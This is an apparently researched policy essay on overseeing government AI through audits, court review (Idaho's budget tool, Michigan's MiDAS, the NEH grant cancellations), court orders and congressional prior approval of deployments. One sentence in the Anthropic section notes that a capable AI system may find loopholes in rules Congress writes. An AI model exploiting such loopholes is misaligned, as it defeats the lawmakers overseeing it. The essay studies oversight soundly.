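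Cost is a harder objection to answer when an agency runs many systems. If each of the 90 high-impact uses in operation at Veterans Affairs needed a recheck as large as the benefits system's, the department would need about 450 full-time staff. Many would need much less, and a nightly automatic test would be enough for some. But inspectors general could not supply the staff. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that three department inspector general offices have at least 25% fewer staff, and that the offices in Cabinet departments are issuing fewer audits.

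False alarms also increase with the number of systems. The benefits system's alarm goes off by mistake about once in 300 weeks. Across 90 systems with alarms like that, the department would get about 16 false alarms a year, which a small team could investigate. If each system had ten such alarms, for different groups and kinds of error, the department would get about 160 a year, or about three a week.

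### Whether audits can stay cheaper than the systems they check

These costs matter to Caputo's argument about the capability-accountability trap. Caputo argues that the cost of overseeing government has historically grown at least as fast as the complexity of what it does. AI offers a way out only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. One way to write the claim is

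C = kXᵇ

where C is the cost of an audit, X is the system's complexity, and k is a constant. Caputo's claim is that b is less than 1. If b is 1, doubling a system's complexity doubles the cost of auditing it. If b is 0.5, the cost rises by only 41%. Caputo accepts that if audit costs rise in proportion to complexity, the proposed system dossier would become one more layer of paperwork and the proposal would fail.

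Caputo gives several reasons to expect a lower cost. Checking an answer generally takes less work than producing it. Auditors can reuse a test on many systems and automate much of the work. Overseers can also learn which audits to trust by comparing an auditor's conclusions with what later happened.

The claim holds up well when a system simply handles more cases. If the benefits system grew to 200,000 claims a week, a random sample of 400 would detect the same rise in the error rate about as well as before, even though the agency would be rechecking 0.2% of claims instead of 2%. SNAP also relies on a small sample, with about 50,000 reviews a year for a program that served 42 million people in 2023.

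More complicated systems require larger samples. The benefits agency already needs a separate sample of about 280 claims from self-employed people. Checking ten groups of similar size and error rate would take 2,800 claims. If the system also handled five kinds of document differently, there would be 50 combinations, and checking each one as carefully would take 14,000 claims. The agency would have to repeat these checks after each major update. If people do the rechecking, costs could grow in proportion to the system's complexity or faster.

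Caputo proposes using AI as the auditor. A second system could read every claim and refer the suspicious ones to a person, and running another copy costs little. This could save a great deal of work, but only if the two systems make different mistakes. If both misread screenshots of pay stubs in the same way, the second system will not refer those claims. Staff would still need to recheck some claims on which the systems agreed, including claims with planted errors, but they might need to check far fewer than 14,000, depending on how reliable the second system is.

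FISMA offers some support for the idea that standard questions keep audits manageable. Auditors completed the 2026 review of CIGIE's systems in about 14 weeks, though CIGIE is a small organization. But the health department's six poor grades are a reason not to judge an audit by its price, and the Board of Veterans' Appeals could have cut the cost of its reviews every year without helping any veterans. A fair test of Caputo's claim has to compare audits that are equally good at finding faults.

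Agencies could start collecting the evidence now by recording, for each high-impact system, the hours spent on audits and the number of versions, data sources, processing steps and groups of people affected. They would also plant known faults and record how many the auditors found. Suppose the benefits system went from three processing steps to six while everything else stayed the same, and auditors needed 2,000 hours instead of 1,000 to find the same share of planted faults, nine out of ten. Audit hours would then have grown in proportion to the system's complexity, as measured by processing steps. Similar results from many systems would cast serious doubt on Caputo's claim.

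## How courts review decisions made with AI

A federal court can order an agency to reopen a claim or stop using a faulty system, which GAO and inspectors general cannot do. But a court can act only after somebody sues over something the agency did to them.

### What a claimant needs before a court can act

A claimant whom the benefits agency wrongly denied in week 12 needs standing to sue, which means a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court can remedy. Lost income easily qualifies. A legal aid office whose only complaint is that the system seems unreliable would probably not have standing of its own.

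The claimant also needs a final agency action. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and determines someone's rights or obligations. The AI's recommendation isn't final because a caseworker still has to confirm it. The official's signature accepting the system's risks probably isn't final either, since it doesn't decide anyone's claim. The denial is final, usually after the claimant has finished the agency's own appeals.

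The judge reviews the administrative record. If the agency leaves out the AI system's log, the judge will see the denial letter and the claimant's documents, but not which version of the model handled the claim or how quickly the caseworker approved the result. The claimant can ask the court to add the log, but judges generally presume that an agency's record is complete, and a claimant who has never seen the log will struggle to explain what is missing.

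Two Supreme Court cases about public land limit how much of an agency's work a judge can examine at once. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), an environmental group challenged the "land withdrawal review program", under which the Bureau of Land Management was deciding, area by area, whether to lift protections against uses such as mining. The Court held that the program was a name for the bureau's "continuing (and thus constantly changing) operations", not an agency action. The group could challenge particular decisions that harmed its members, but would have to take its wider complaints to the agency or Congress.

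In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management was failing its legal duty to protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a judge can order an agency to act only when the law requires a specific action. A general duty to protect land was too broad for courts to enforce, because judges would end up managing the land.

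These rulings are the main reason courts are badly placed to provide continuing oversight. The benefits system is also a constantly changing operation, and a suit demanding that the agency monitor it properly would probably fail for the same reason as the Utah suit. But a judge could enforce a statute that required the agency to recheck 400 claims every week and publish the result.

Courts can sometimes correct a faulty practice by reviewing the individual decisions it affected. *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986) concerned an unpublished Social Security policy of presuming that many people with mental illness could work. The Supreme Court let people join a class action even if they had missed the deadline to sue or had not finished their appeals, partly because they could not have known about the policy. Claimants who accepted a denial by version 2.4 could make a similar argument, but they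 would find it harder to win, because Social Security officials had adopted their policy deliberately, while the fault in version 2.4 was an accident.

### The tests a judge applies

The Administrative Procedure Act directs courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". A judge applying this test checks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect it to the result, but does not decide the claim afresh. The agency's lawyers can't supply better reasons later. Benefits laws often set a similar test, under which the judge checks whether substantial evidence supports the decision.

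The claimant in week 12 would have an easy case, because the denial letter cites missing proof of income and the file contains a pay stub. A judge could send the claim back after reading those two documents, without asking why the software missed the pay stub. The ruling would not help the other 999 or so people wrongly denied that week.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process gives people a right to fair procedures before the government takes away something that belongs to them, including benefits they already receive. The Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection, though several appeals courts have held that they do. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a judge weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. This test suits automated systems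 because a judge must ask how often the procedure goes wrong to assess the risk of error.

The 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, but judges can still find an agency's reading persuasive and must respect any discretion that Congress gave the agency. They also still apply a more forgiving standard to facts and technical judgments. Which standard applies could matter a lot for AI. If someone had configured an agency's AI system to reject screenshots because they did not count as "proof of income" under the statute, the judge would decide independently what the phrase means. If the system simply read screenshots badly, the judge would ask only whether the agency had acted reasonably. Without good records, the judge and the parties might not know which had happened.

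### Idaho's budget tool

A clear example of a court examining an automated system is *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, which Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho decided in 2016. Idaho's Medicaid program pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community. Each year an assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and software turned the answers into a budget. One participant's budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for the person's age, added $8,881.87 for their living situation, and adjusted the total for other needs.

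In 2011 Idaho sent program participants notices of lower budgets without explaining the cuts. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represented the participants, the state claimed the reasons were "trade secrets". Participants sued, and the court stopped the cuts and made the state disclose how it had calculated the budgets.

Their lawyers could then question the people who had built the tool. The state had started with 3,512 participants' records, but so many were wrong or incomplete that its software could use only 733. Officials estimated that the tool gave up to 15% of people too little. They knew they should recalibrate it every year but had not, and they had never counted how many people had inadequate budgets. Staff had previously reviewed some of the tool's budgets and raised 62% of them, but the state had abolished that process. People with unusually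 bad budgets may have been more likely to get a review, so 62% is not the tool's error rate, but it is still a very bad result.

The state replied that the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics" and ruled that the tool's unreliability and the appeal process both violated due process. Participants who appealed had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", but the state had no written definition of that phrase and did not explain its denials.

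Winmill gave the state 90 days to produce plans for improving and regularly testing the tool, defining the appeal standard, and making sure every participant had someone competent to help them. The limits in *Lujan* did not apply because they come from the Administrative Procedure Act, and the participants had sued a state under the U.S. Constitution.

State officials had planned to test the tool regularly, but on their lawyers' advice they stopped all testing and improvement during the lawsuit. Lawyers have reason to give such advice because a test that finds errors can become evidence for the other side. The benefits agency's lawyers might give the same advice about the weekly recheck.

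### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan used its MiDAS system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, from about 2013 the software compared records and flagged discrepancies, sent the person a questionnaire, applied a logic tree to the answers, and then collected the money by taking tax refunds and garnishing wages.

Michigan's MiDAS system made fraud decisions without human involvement, according to the summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. If someone reported no income for one week of a quarter in which they had earned some, MiDAS automatically found fraud. This could happen to a person who worked in January, lost the job in February and reported both truthfully. Questionnaires were sent to people's online accounts and did not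 explain why the system had flagged them. Failing to return one also led to a finding of fraud, according to the summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

Courts agreed that Michigan's use of the system was wrong but disagreed about who should be held liable. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reported that the 2023 panel sharply criticized the state's use of the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not face a jury over it.

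Workers did better in state court. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), they argued before the Michigan Supreme Court that the agency had violated their due process rights under the state constitution. The 4–3 ruling allows about 40,000 of them to sue for damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* quotes the court's rule that money damages are available unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or another branch has provided an adequate remedy.

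People wronged by a federal agency are much less likely to win damages. A month or so earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had nearly eliminated damages claims based directly on the federal Constitution unless Congress authorizes them, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022). A claimant wrongly denied benefits could still recover them, but probably not compensation for being evicted in the meantime. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should create a right to damages when the federal government uses AI to violate people's rights. A modest fixed sum for each wrongful denial might be the easiest to administer, though Congress would also have to decide whether to pay it for honest mistakes.

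Idaho's system used a spreadsheet formula, and Michigan's used rules that programmers had written, so lawyers could find the exact step that went wrong. That would be much harder with a modern language model, because even its developers can't fully explain its output.

### Humanities grants and a chatbot

A more recent federal case did involve a chatbot. In 2025 DOGE canceled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Its lead investigators admitted under oath that they had used ChatGPT in searching for projects to cut based on material about diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

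Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan permanently barred the government from enforcing its terminations of more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. She ruled that the law creating the endowment did not authorize the terminations and that they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes her finding that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct.

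Feldesman, a law firm, calls this an important precedent. It is useful, although a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges. An agency that adopts a chatbot's answer is responsible for it, just as it would be for an intern's list. But the judge did not have to decide how accurate ChatGPT was, because picking out grants for their viewpoint would have been unlawful even if the chatbot had classified every one correctly. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a judge would rule on the benefits system, which has a lawful purpose but makes errors.

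### Deference to audit

Caputo has proposed a standard of review for systems like that, called deference to audit. The argument has four steps:

1. Judges can't reliably tell whether a complicated model works, and an agency's explanation of an output may not describe what produced it.
2. Technical auditors can test how the model behaves.
3. Judges can tell whether the agency carried out the required tests and whether someone independent verified them.
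4. Judges should therefore presume that the technical part of a decision is reasonable if the agency has passed such an audit, and be more skeptical if it has not.

To earn the presumption, an agency would have to produce the system dossier, stress-test the system, evaluate its performance, and maintain its monitoring and change logs. The agency would also need independent verification that it had met the standards. Courts and Congress would ultimately decide what an audit requires, though they could delegate the details, for example to OMB.

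A challenger could rebut the presumption by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit missed. Arguing that AI in general is untrustworthy would not be enough. The dossier would contain the agency's evidence that the system works, but it might also record the weakness that the challenger needs to prove.

The presumption would not protect the denials made by version 2.4. The agency's tests covered version 2.3, it installed the update without testing it, and it ignored its own 4% limit for two weeks. A claimant's lawyer could establish all of this from the file in an afternoon. The presumption has to end whenever the agency makes a material change without testing it, because otherwise a good audit of an old version would protect decisions made by a faulty new version.

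In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court barred judges from requiring more procedure than the law does, so they can't adopt the whole proposal. Congress could require the audits by statute. Until then, a judge could treat a good audit as evidence that an agency acted reasonably, which would give agencies some of the incentive Caputo wants. This would also weaken the case for the advice Idaho officials received, since an agency that stopped testing would lose its best defense.

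### Would ordinary reasons or closer scrutiny work better?

Courts could instead require agencies to explain AI-assisted decisions as they explain any others. Caputo objects that an agency may invent its reasons afterwards, so a judge who accepts them learns only that the agency can give a plausible explanation. This is a strong objection to treating reasons as proof that a system works, but not to giving them to claimants, who can answer a denial letter without understanding the software. Audit certificates could not replace the notices that the appeals court required in the Idaho case, which had to be detailed enough for people to prepare a response.

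A judge could also examine the system more closely. Winmill did this well with the Idaho tool, whose makers threw away most of their data and never checked the results. A judge can see those problems without training in machine learning, so the first step of Caputo's argument is too pessimistic about systems with basic faults. It is more convincing about repairs. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the Idaho tool, and Winmill left the solution to them because an agreed plan would be better than one the court imposed.

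Close scrutiny is also expensive. The participants' lawyers filed thousands of pages, and the court awarded them $400,234 in fees for the first four years. Few claimants could find lawyers willing to do that much work over one denied claim.

The best arrangement would use all three methods for different questions. Claimants would always get reasons for the decisions in their own cases. Judges would presume that an audited system was technically reasonable, but look closely at a system that had no audit or at any specific flaw a challenger found. This is more generous to claimants than Caputo's proposal might sound, though Caputo's limits on the presumption also favor claimants.

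### Friendly auditors

The proposal's biggest weakness is that agencies might choose lenient auditors. Virginia's food-aid officials, for instance, hired a consultant who taught their staff to hide errors. Caputo would therefore have the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general check the work of an agency's own auditors.

The reliability of the presumption would depend on the auditor. Suppose 20 out of 100 government systems have a serious fault. A strict auditor catches 18 of them and wrongly fails four of the 80 sound systems. Of the 78 systems that pass, two, or about 3%, are faulty. A lenient auditor catches only six faulty systems and fails none of the sound ones. Of the 94 that pass, 14, or about 15%, are faulty. Judges would be making a serious mistake if they deferred equally to both auditors.

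Congress could solve much of this by having the inspector general assign the auditor, so that the program could not look for a lenient one. It could also require auditors to publish how many deliberately planted faults they find. An audit by someone the program chose would still be worth reading, but it should not receive the presumption. The Office of Management and Budget would be an awkward choice to set the standards, because it also presses agencies to adopt AI quickly.

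### When a sound system wrongs one person

A judge who treated a passed audit as proof that the agency had decided a particular claim correctly would often be wrong. Before the update, the benefits system wrongly denied 2% of all claimants. Because the agency approved most claims, those errors made up 8% of its denials, or 400 of about 4,950 a week. The share of wrong denials would be higher still among people who sue, since they probably have better cases than average.

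Caputo limits the presumption to the technical parts of a decision, which should prevent this if judges apply the limit carefully. The audit would rebut the argument that the agency should not have used the system at all, but not the evidence of the pay stub. Courts would still review the facts of each claim, the meaning of the statute and the fairness of the appeal in the ordinary way.

Overworked judges may not always separate whether an AI system passed its audit from whether an individual claim has merit, and agency lawyers would mention the audit in every brief. A statute could reduce this confusion by stating that a passed audit is not evidence about the merits of an individual claim.

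### Reopening thousands of decisions

A court that finds an agency's action unlawful can set it aside (vacatur) or send it back for the agency to reconsider (remand). If the court only remands the decision, it can stay in force while the agency reconsiders it. Caputo warns that setting aside every decision by a mass claims system could harm people the fault did not affect and overwhelm the agency with work. But vacatur might be necessary if the system had systematically denied eligible people.

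Suppose version 2.4 had run for ten weeks before a judge ruled, and that staff could decide a claim again in half an hour. Suppose also that 20,000 of its denials cited missing proof of income, including all 6,000 that the update caused. The judge would have these options:

| What the agency must reopen | Decisions | Years of work for one person | Wrong denials it could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
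| Every decision | 200,000 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Every denial | About 55,400 | 14 | 10,000 |
| Denials citing missing proof of income | 20,000 | 5 | At least 6,000 |

Reopening approvals would not help people who were wrongly denied, and it might frighten people already receiving money. The narrowest order would help the most people per hour of work, but up to 4,000 people affected by ordinary mistakes would still need to appeal. A judge could reasonably start with that order, but only if the agency's log recorded which version of the system handled each claim and the reason for each denial.

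An order that protects everyone affected might also require a class action. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions protecting people outside the case. It did not decide whether judges can still set aside an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. Idaho's participants sued as a class, so the court could protect all of them. Its order restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*.

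A recent funding case that was not about AI shows another limit on what courts can do. In August 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the administration's mass freeze on grants but said it could not force agencies to pay them out, according to *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026). Benefits claimants are often better placed than grant recipients, because benefits laws such as the Social Security Act let a judge reverse a denial.

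In the other case, OMB withdrew the memorandum behind an earlier funding pause, and the appeals court in Washington then threw out an order against the pause because the dispute was over (Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*). In the same way, the benefits agency could restore version 2.3 a week before a hearing and argue that nothing was left to decide. That might end a request to ban version 2.4, but it should not end the case of anyone still owed money.

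### Narrower orders and secret manuals

A judge can stop the harm without shutting down the whole system. A targeted injunction could let version 2.4 keep approving claims while caseworkers decided the rest without seeing its recommendations. The roughly 14,400 people a week it recommends approving would still get quick answers. The agency could ask the judge to lift the order once it had tested a repaired version.

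A protective order lets a court see a vendor's secrets without making them public. In Idaho, assessors used a copyrighted booklet to score program participants' abilities, and the state would not let participants use the booklet at appeal hearings. The publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and let people learn the answers in advance. Judge Winmill ruled that participants needed the scoring pages to prove mistakes, and that a protective order and limited access would address most of the publisher's concerns.

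That solution failed when Idaho chose a replacement tool. The new tool's publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual, and a magistrate judge ruled in 2023 that withholding it throughout the process "defies logic", according to ACLU of Idaho (2023). The publisher then stopped working with the state, which had to restart its search. Before signing a contract, agencies should settle with the vendor what claimants and courts may see, because they can still choose another vendor if it refuses.

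### Court-appointed monitors

Courts can also supervise an agency for years after a ruling. In a 2016 settlement, Idaho agreed to build a new budget tool and aimed to finish by 2019. The court later set a deadline of June 2022, which the state missed. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025), Judge Winmill appointed a special master, an outsider who oversees compliance for the court, in November 2024 to help the parties choose and introduce a new tool. In March 2025 he held the state in contempt and ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring.

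The state blamed federal funding conditions and the publisher's refusal to release the manual, and Winmill called its claim of substantial compliance a close call. A document attached to minutes of the Idaho Legislature (2026) also cites new concerns that the participants' lawyers raised in spring 2022. But the state had decided on its own to delay the new tool when it could have asked the court for more time.

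The case began in January 2012, and the new system was still unfinished according to the ACLU's account, last updated in November 2025. The effort to replace the tool has gone very badly, but participants have done better than that suggests because the settlement let them keep an older, higher budget while they waited. Judges designing orders for the benefits system should include a similar provision, because an agency has much more reason to hurry if the temporary arrangement favors claimants.

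Caputo would let courts order outside audits where an agency's problems are deep-rooted. For the benefits system, an order could require an independent auditor to recheck 400 claims every week and report to the judge until the error rate had stayed below 4% for six months. That would give a court something close to continuing oversight, with a clear end point. Federal claimants would first have to prove a violation serious enough to justify the order, and the ruling in the Utah case would make an appeals court wary of anything broader.

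### AI that obeys court orders automatically

O'Keefe and colleagues ask, as a research question, whether designers could make government AI comply with court orders automatically, but they do not propose a design. Ordinary software could probably carry out a simple order. If a judge banned version 2.4 from recommending denials, the agency's system could check the court's digital signature, switch to version 2.3 and record the time.

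Most court orders require interpretation. If a judge orders an agency to reopen the claims of everyone harmed by an update to its AI system, someone must decide whom the order covers. An AI system making that decision could misread the order and mishandle thousands of claims. It would also have to recognize when a higher court had paused the order, and reject forgeries, since a fake order could stop payments to an entire state. A sensible design would limit automatic compliance to a few standard commands, such as pausing denials or preserving records, and leave the rest to officials.

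The executive branch would still control the software, so officials determined to defy a court could disable the feature. But they would have to do so deliberately, and the log would record it, whereas an agency can now disobey an order simply by being slow.

An agency using AI could also act too quickly for a court to prevent harm, even without any disobedience. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this problem open. Suppose the benefits agency used its system to review 500,000 current recipients overnight and stopped thousands of payments the next morning. A ruling three days later would come too late for someone whose rent was due. Congress could require agencies to wait 14 days after sending a letter before making any AI-assisted cut. That would cost the government up to two weeks of payments to people who turned out to be ineligible, but it would give eligible recipients time to find a missing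 pay stub or get a lawyer.

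## How Congress could approve AI deployments and follow them afterwards

A president could impose that 14-day wait by executive order, but the next president could cancel it, so a lasting rule would have to come from Congress. Congress usually exercises its other powers after an agency has started using an AI system. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes requiring agencies to get a vote in Congress before they begin a few especially dangerous uses.

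### The tools Congress already has

A statute is the most durable tool, because it survives a change of president and courts can enforce a specific duty. But legislators have to write it before they know how the system will behave.

Congress can refuse to pay for a system or attach conditions to the money. For example, the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' computers, is supporting a Social Security Administration project to use AI in processing disability claims, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026). Congress could make further payments for such a project depend on published error rates. Cutting off the money is riskier. If Congress stopped funding the hypothetical benefits system without paying for more caseworkers, 20,000 people a week might wait much longer for a decision.

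Hearings and letters take little effort and can embarrass an agency into acting. A subpoena is stronger, but the majority party normally controls its use, and a court fight over it can outlast the Congress that issued it.

Congress can also require agencies to report a short set of figures every month, which committees can then ask about in briefings. The Partnership for Public Service found that Congress lacks timely information about agencies' AI, and recommends that committees invite regular briefings because mandated reports don't keep pace with the technology. Monthly figures combined with briefings would work better than voluntary briefings alone, because an agency giving a voluntary briefing can choose what to leave out.

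### AI rules in the annual defense bill

Members of Congress often attach AI rules to the National Defense Authorization Act because it is one of the few bills Congress passes every year. The requirement for public AI inventories became law that way in 2022. The act for fiscal year 2026 has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

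One provision now requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of waiving reviews of an autonomous weapon. Under the Pentagon's directive, senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. The notice must explain what the waiver covers, why the department granted it and how long it should last. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex. M-25-21 requires civilian agencies to report waivers to OMB, but not to Congress. The Pentagon doesn't have to notify the committees again if it extends a waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update.

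Another provision requires the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses. The method is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028, about two years after the act passed. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The threshold could require the Pentagon to assess an office assistant but not a targeting tool with 40 users. Congress should replace it with a threshold based on how much harm a system could do.

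The act also required the Pentagon to create a committee of senior officials by April 2026 to plan for advanced AI. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, but it has no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the department had created it on time or that it had met. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on the department's plans. Basumallik and colleagues think sustained interest from even one member of Congress could keep the committee from becoming a formality. That seems right, since its officials could otherwise leave the report to junior staff.

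The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the act for fiscal year 2027 on December 8, 2026. One section of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) creates a pilot program for software that manages the data security of AI systems. The Senate committee's own June draft had much broader rules for military AI, though negotiators often change or drop committee proposals.

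The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that that draft would have required autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also have barred AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and created a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Much of the draft came from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. But the draft gave the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, and it was less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' bills.

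A House subcommittee's draft also included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee. Both chambers' interest in incident reports is encouraging, because M-25-21 does not require them from civilian agencies. Congress could have learned about version 2.4 through a similar program for civilian agencies.

### Why the Anthropic dispute led to a proposal for prior approval

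Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had found one designation to be unlawful retaliation. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company.

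On September 25, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The designation kept Anthropic out of military contracts while the company considered asking the full court to review the decision. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that an overly constrained model would shut down during an operation. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

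A company and a cabinet secretary were negotiating over whether AI should be used for mass surveillance of Americans. Whichever side was right, neither is a good substitute for Congress, because a company can change its terms or lose the contract, and a secretary wants as few limits as possible. O'Keefe thinks Congress should settle many of these questions by statute, but that it can't anticipate every choice that goes into an AI system. A capable system may also find loopholes in the rules Congress writes.

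O'Keefe therefore borrows from the way the Senate confirms senior officials. Senators judge a nominee's record and temperament without writing a rule for every decision the nominee will face. They confirm department heads but not most employees, which made sense when one employee could do only limited damage. If a few AI systems came to do most of a department's work, their design might matter as much as the choice of secretary. The comparison is weaker after the vote, because an approved AI system, unlike a confirmed official, could be replaced overnight with a slightly different version.

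### How the approval process would work

Congress would first list the "protected use cases", the areas of government where it wants to approve AI in advance. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments as candidates. In these areas, AI could threaten the constitutional order, and a remedy after the fact is often inadequate. The benefits system would not be on this list, which is reasonable because a claimant can appeal a denial and recover the money, and a vote in Congress would delay improvements to an ordinary service.

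The law would then ban AI in those areas unless Congress had authorized it. O'Keefe compares this to the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the regular military from enforcing domestic law without authorization from Congress or the Constitution.

The ban would have two standing exemptions. The first might cover narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task, because they are unlikely to replace officials on a destabilizing scale. This could exempt some of the government's most disputed tools. For instance, the face-matching app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses is arguably narrow AI, so Congress would still need other safeguards for it.

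The second exemption would cover development and testing, since an agency can't propose a well-specified system without building one. O'Keefe wants Congress to fund prototypes generously, partly so that vendors will take part despite the risk of rejection. Congress would have to define testing narrowly, because agencies have already moved AI tools back into pilots, which lets them avoid reporting on safeguards. A good rule would bar agencies from questioning, searching or charging anyone because of a test result.

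When the agency was ready, the executive branch would send Congress a detailed request describing the models, safeguards, users, purposes and test results, and proposing which later changes the agency could make on its own. After negotiations, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill to authorize that deployment. The president would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override a veto.

Congress couldn't leave the decision to a committee. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights or duties only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. This makes an approval hard to withdraw. If a system turned out badly but the president wanted to keep it, opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Sunset dates, which O'Keefe recommends for risky systems, largely solve this problem. The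 approval would end on a fixed date unless Congress passed another law, so the president would need Congress's support to keep the system.

Congress would also specify which changes the agency could make without another vote. O'Keefe would allow changes to security, the user interface and core functions, but not new and riskier uses. Under this rule, an update like version 2.4 could avoid another vote, because its vendor would call it maintenance of a core function. The approval should therefore also limit how much an update may change the system's results, which is the idea behind Caputo's test for a material model change.

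Officials who willfully broke the ban and vendors who willfully helped them would face civil and criminal penalties. The Justice Department might be reluctant to prosecute its own staff, and the president could pardon them for federal crimes. The penalties would probably deter vendors more, because their lawyers would want to see the authorizing law before the company switched anything on.

### A system that searches agency records for crimes

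O'Keefe's main example is an AI system that combines information from many agencies with purchased data, public camera footage and intelligence. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It might catch thousands of criminals, but a malicious government could use it to look for crimes by its opponents while ignoring those of its allies. People charged this way would have trouble defending themselves, because courts seldom accept claims of selective prosecution.

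Suppose the Justice Department asked Congress to approve a smaller version that looks only for mortgage fraud. The approval might contain these terms.

| Subject | Hypothetical term |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find mortgage fraud that cost lenders more than $100,000. The department may not search for other crimes. |
| Data | Mortgage applications and property records. No camera footage, intelligence files or purchased location data. |
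| Users | 60 trained investigators, each with a separate login |
| Searches by name | The software rejects them unless a supervisor records evidence against that person first. |
| Action on a result | An investigator must find independent evidence before asking a judge for a warrant. |
| Permitted changes | Security fixes, interface changes and updates that alter fewer than 1% of results on a fixed test set |
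| Changes that need a new vote | New data sources, new crimes or permission for the system to request warrants |
| Reports | Monthly figures to the judiciary committees, and access to the search log for auditors |
| End date | Two years after approval, or 30 days after a missed report |

Committee staff would need to examine the test results closely. Suppose the system screened ten million applications, of which one in 1,000 was fraudulent. If it caught 90% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest applications, it would flag 9,000 guilty people and 99,900 innocent ones. Only about one flagged person in 12 would have committed fraud. A department official could truthfully tell a hearing that the system was 99% accurate on honest applicants, so a member would need to ask what share of the flagged people were guilty. If the department cut the false-flag rate to 0.1%, that share would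 rise to almost half.

The investigators could not follow up 108,900 flags, so somebody would have to choose which ones to pursue, and a government could most easily abuse the system at this step. Suppose the flagged people were evenly divided between the two main parties and the department opened 5,000 cases. Random selection would give about 2,500 from each party. If 3,000 came from the opposition, the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance, though investigators might have had a legitimate reason for it, such as choosing the largest losses. Outside auditors could run this check using voter rolls in states that record party membership, so that the department never held a list of flagged people and their parties.

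A statistical check would not reveal a search aimed at ten prominent opponents among 5,000 ordinary cases. To find one, auditors would need the log of searches by name and the evidence that supervisors recorded. Congress could also require a published rule for how the software chooses cases and a written reason for every exception.

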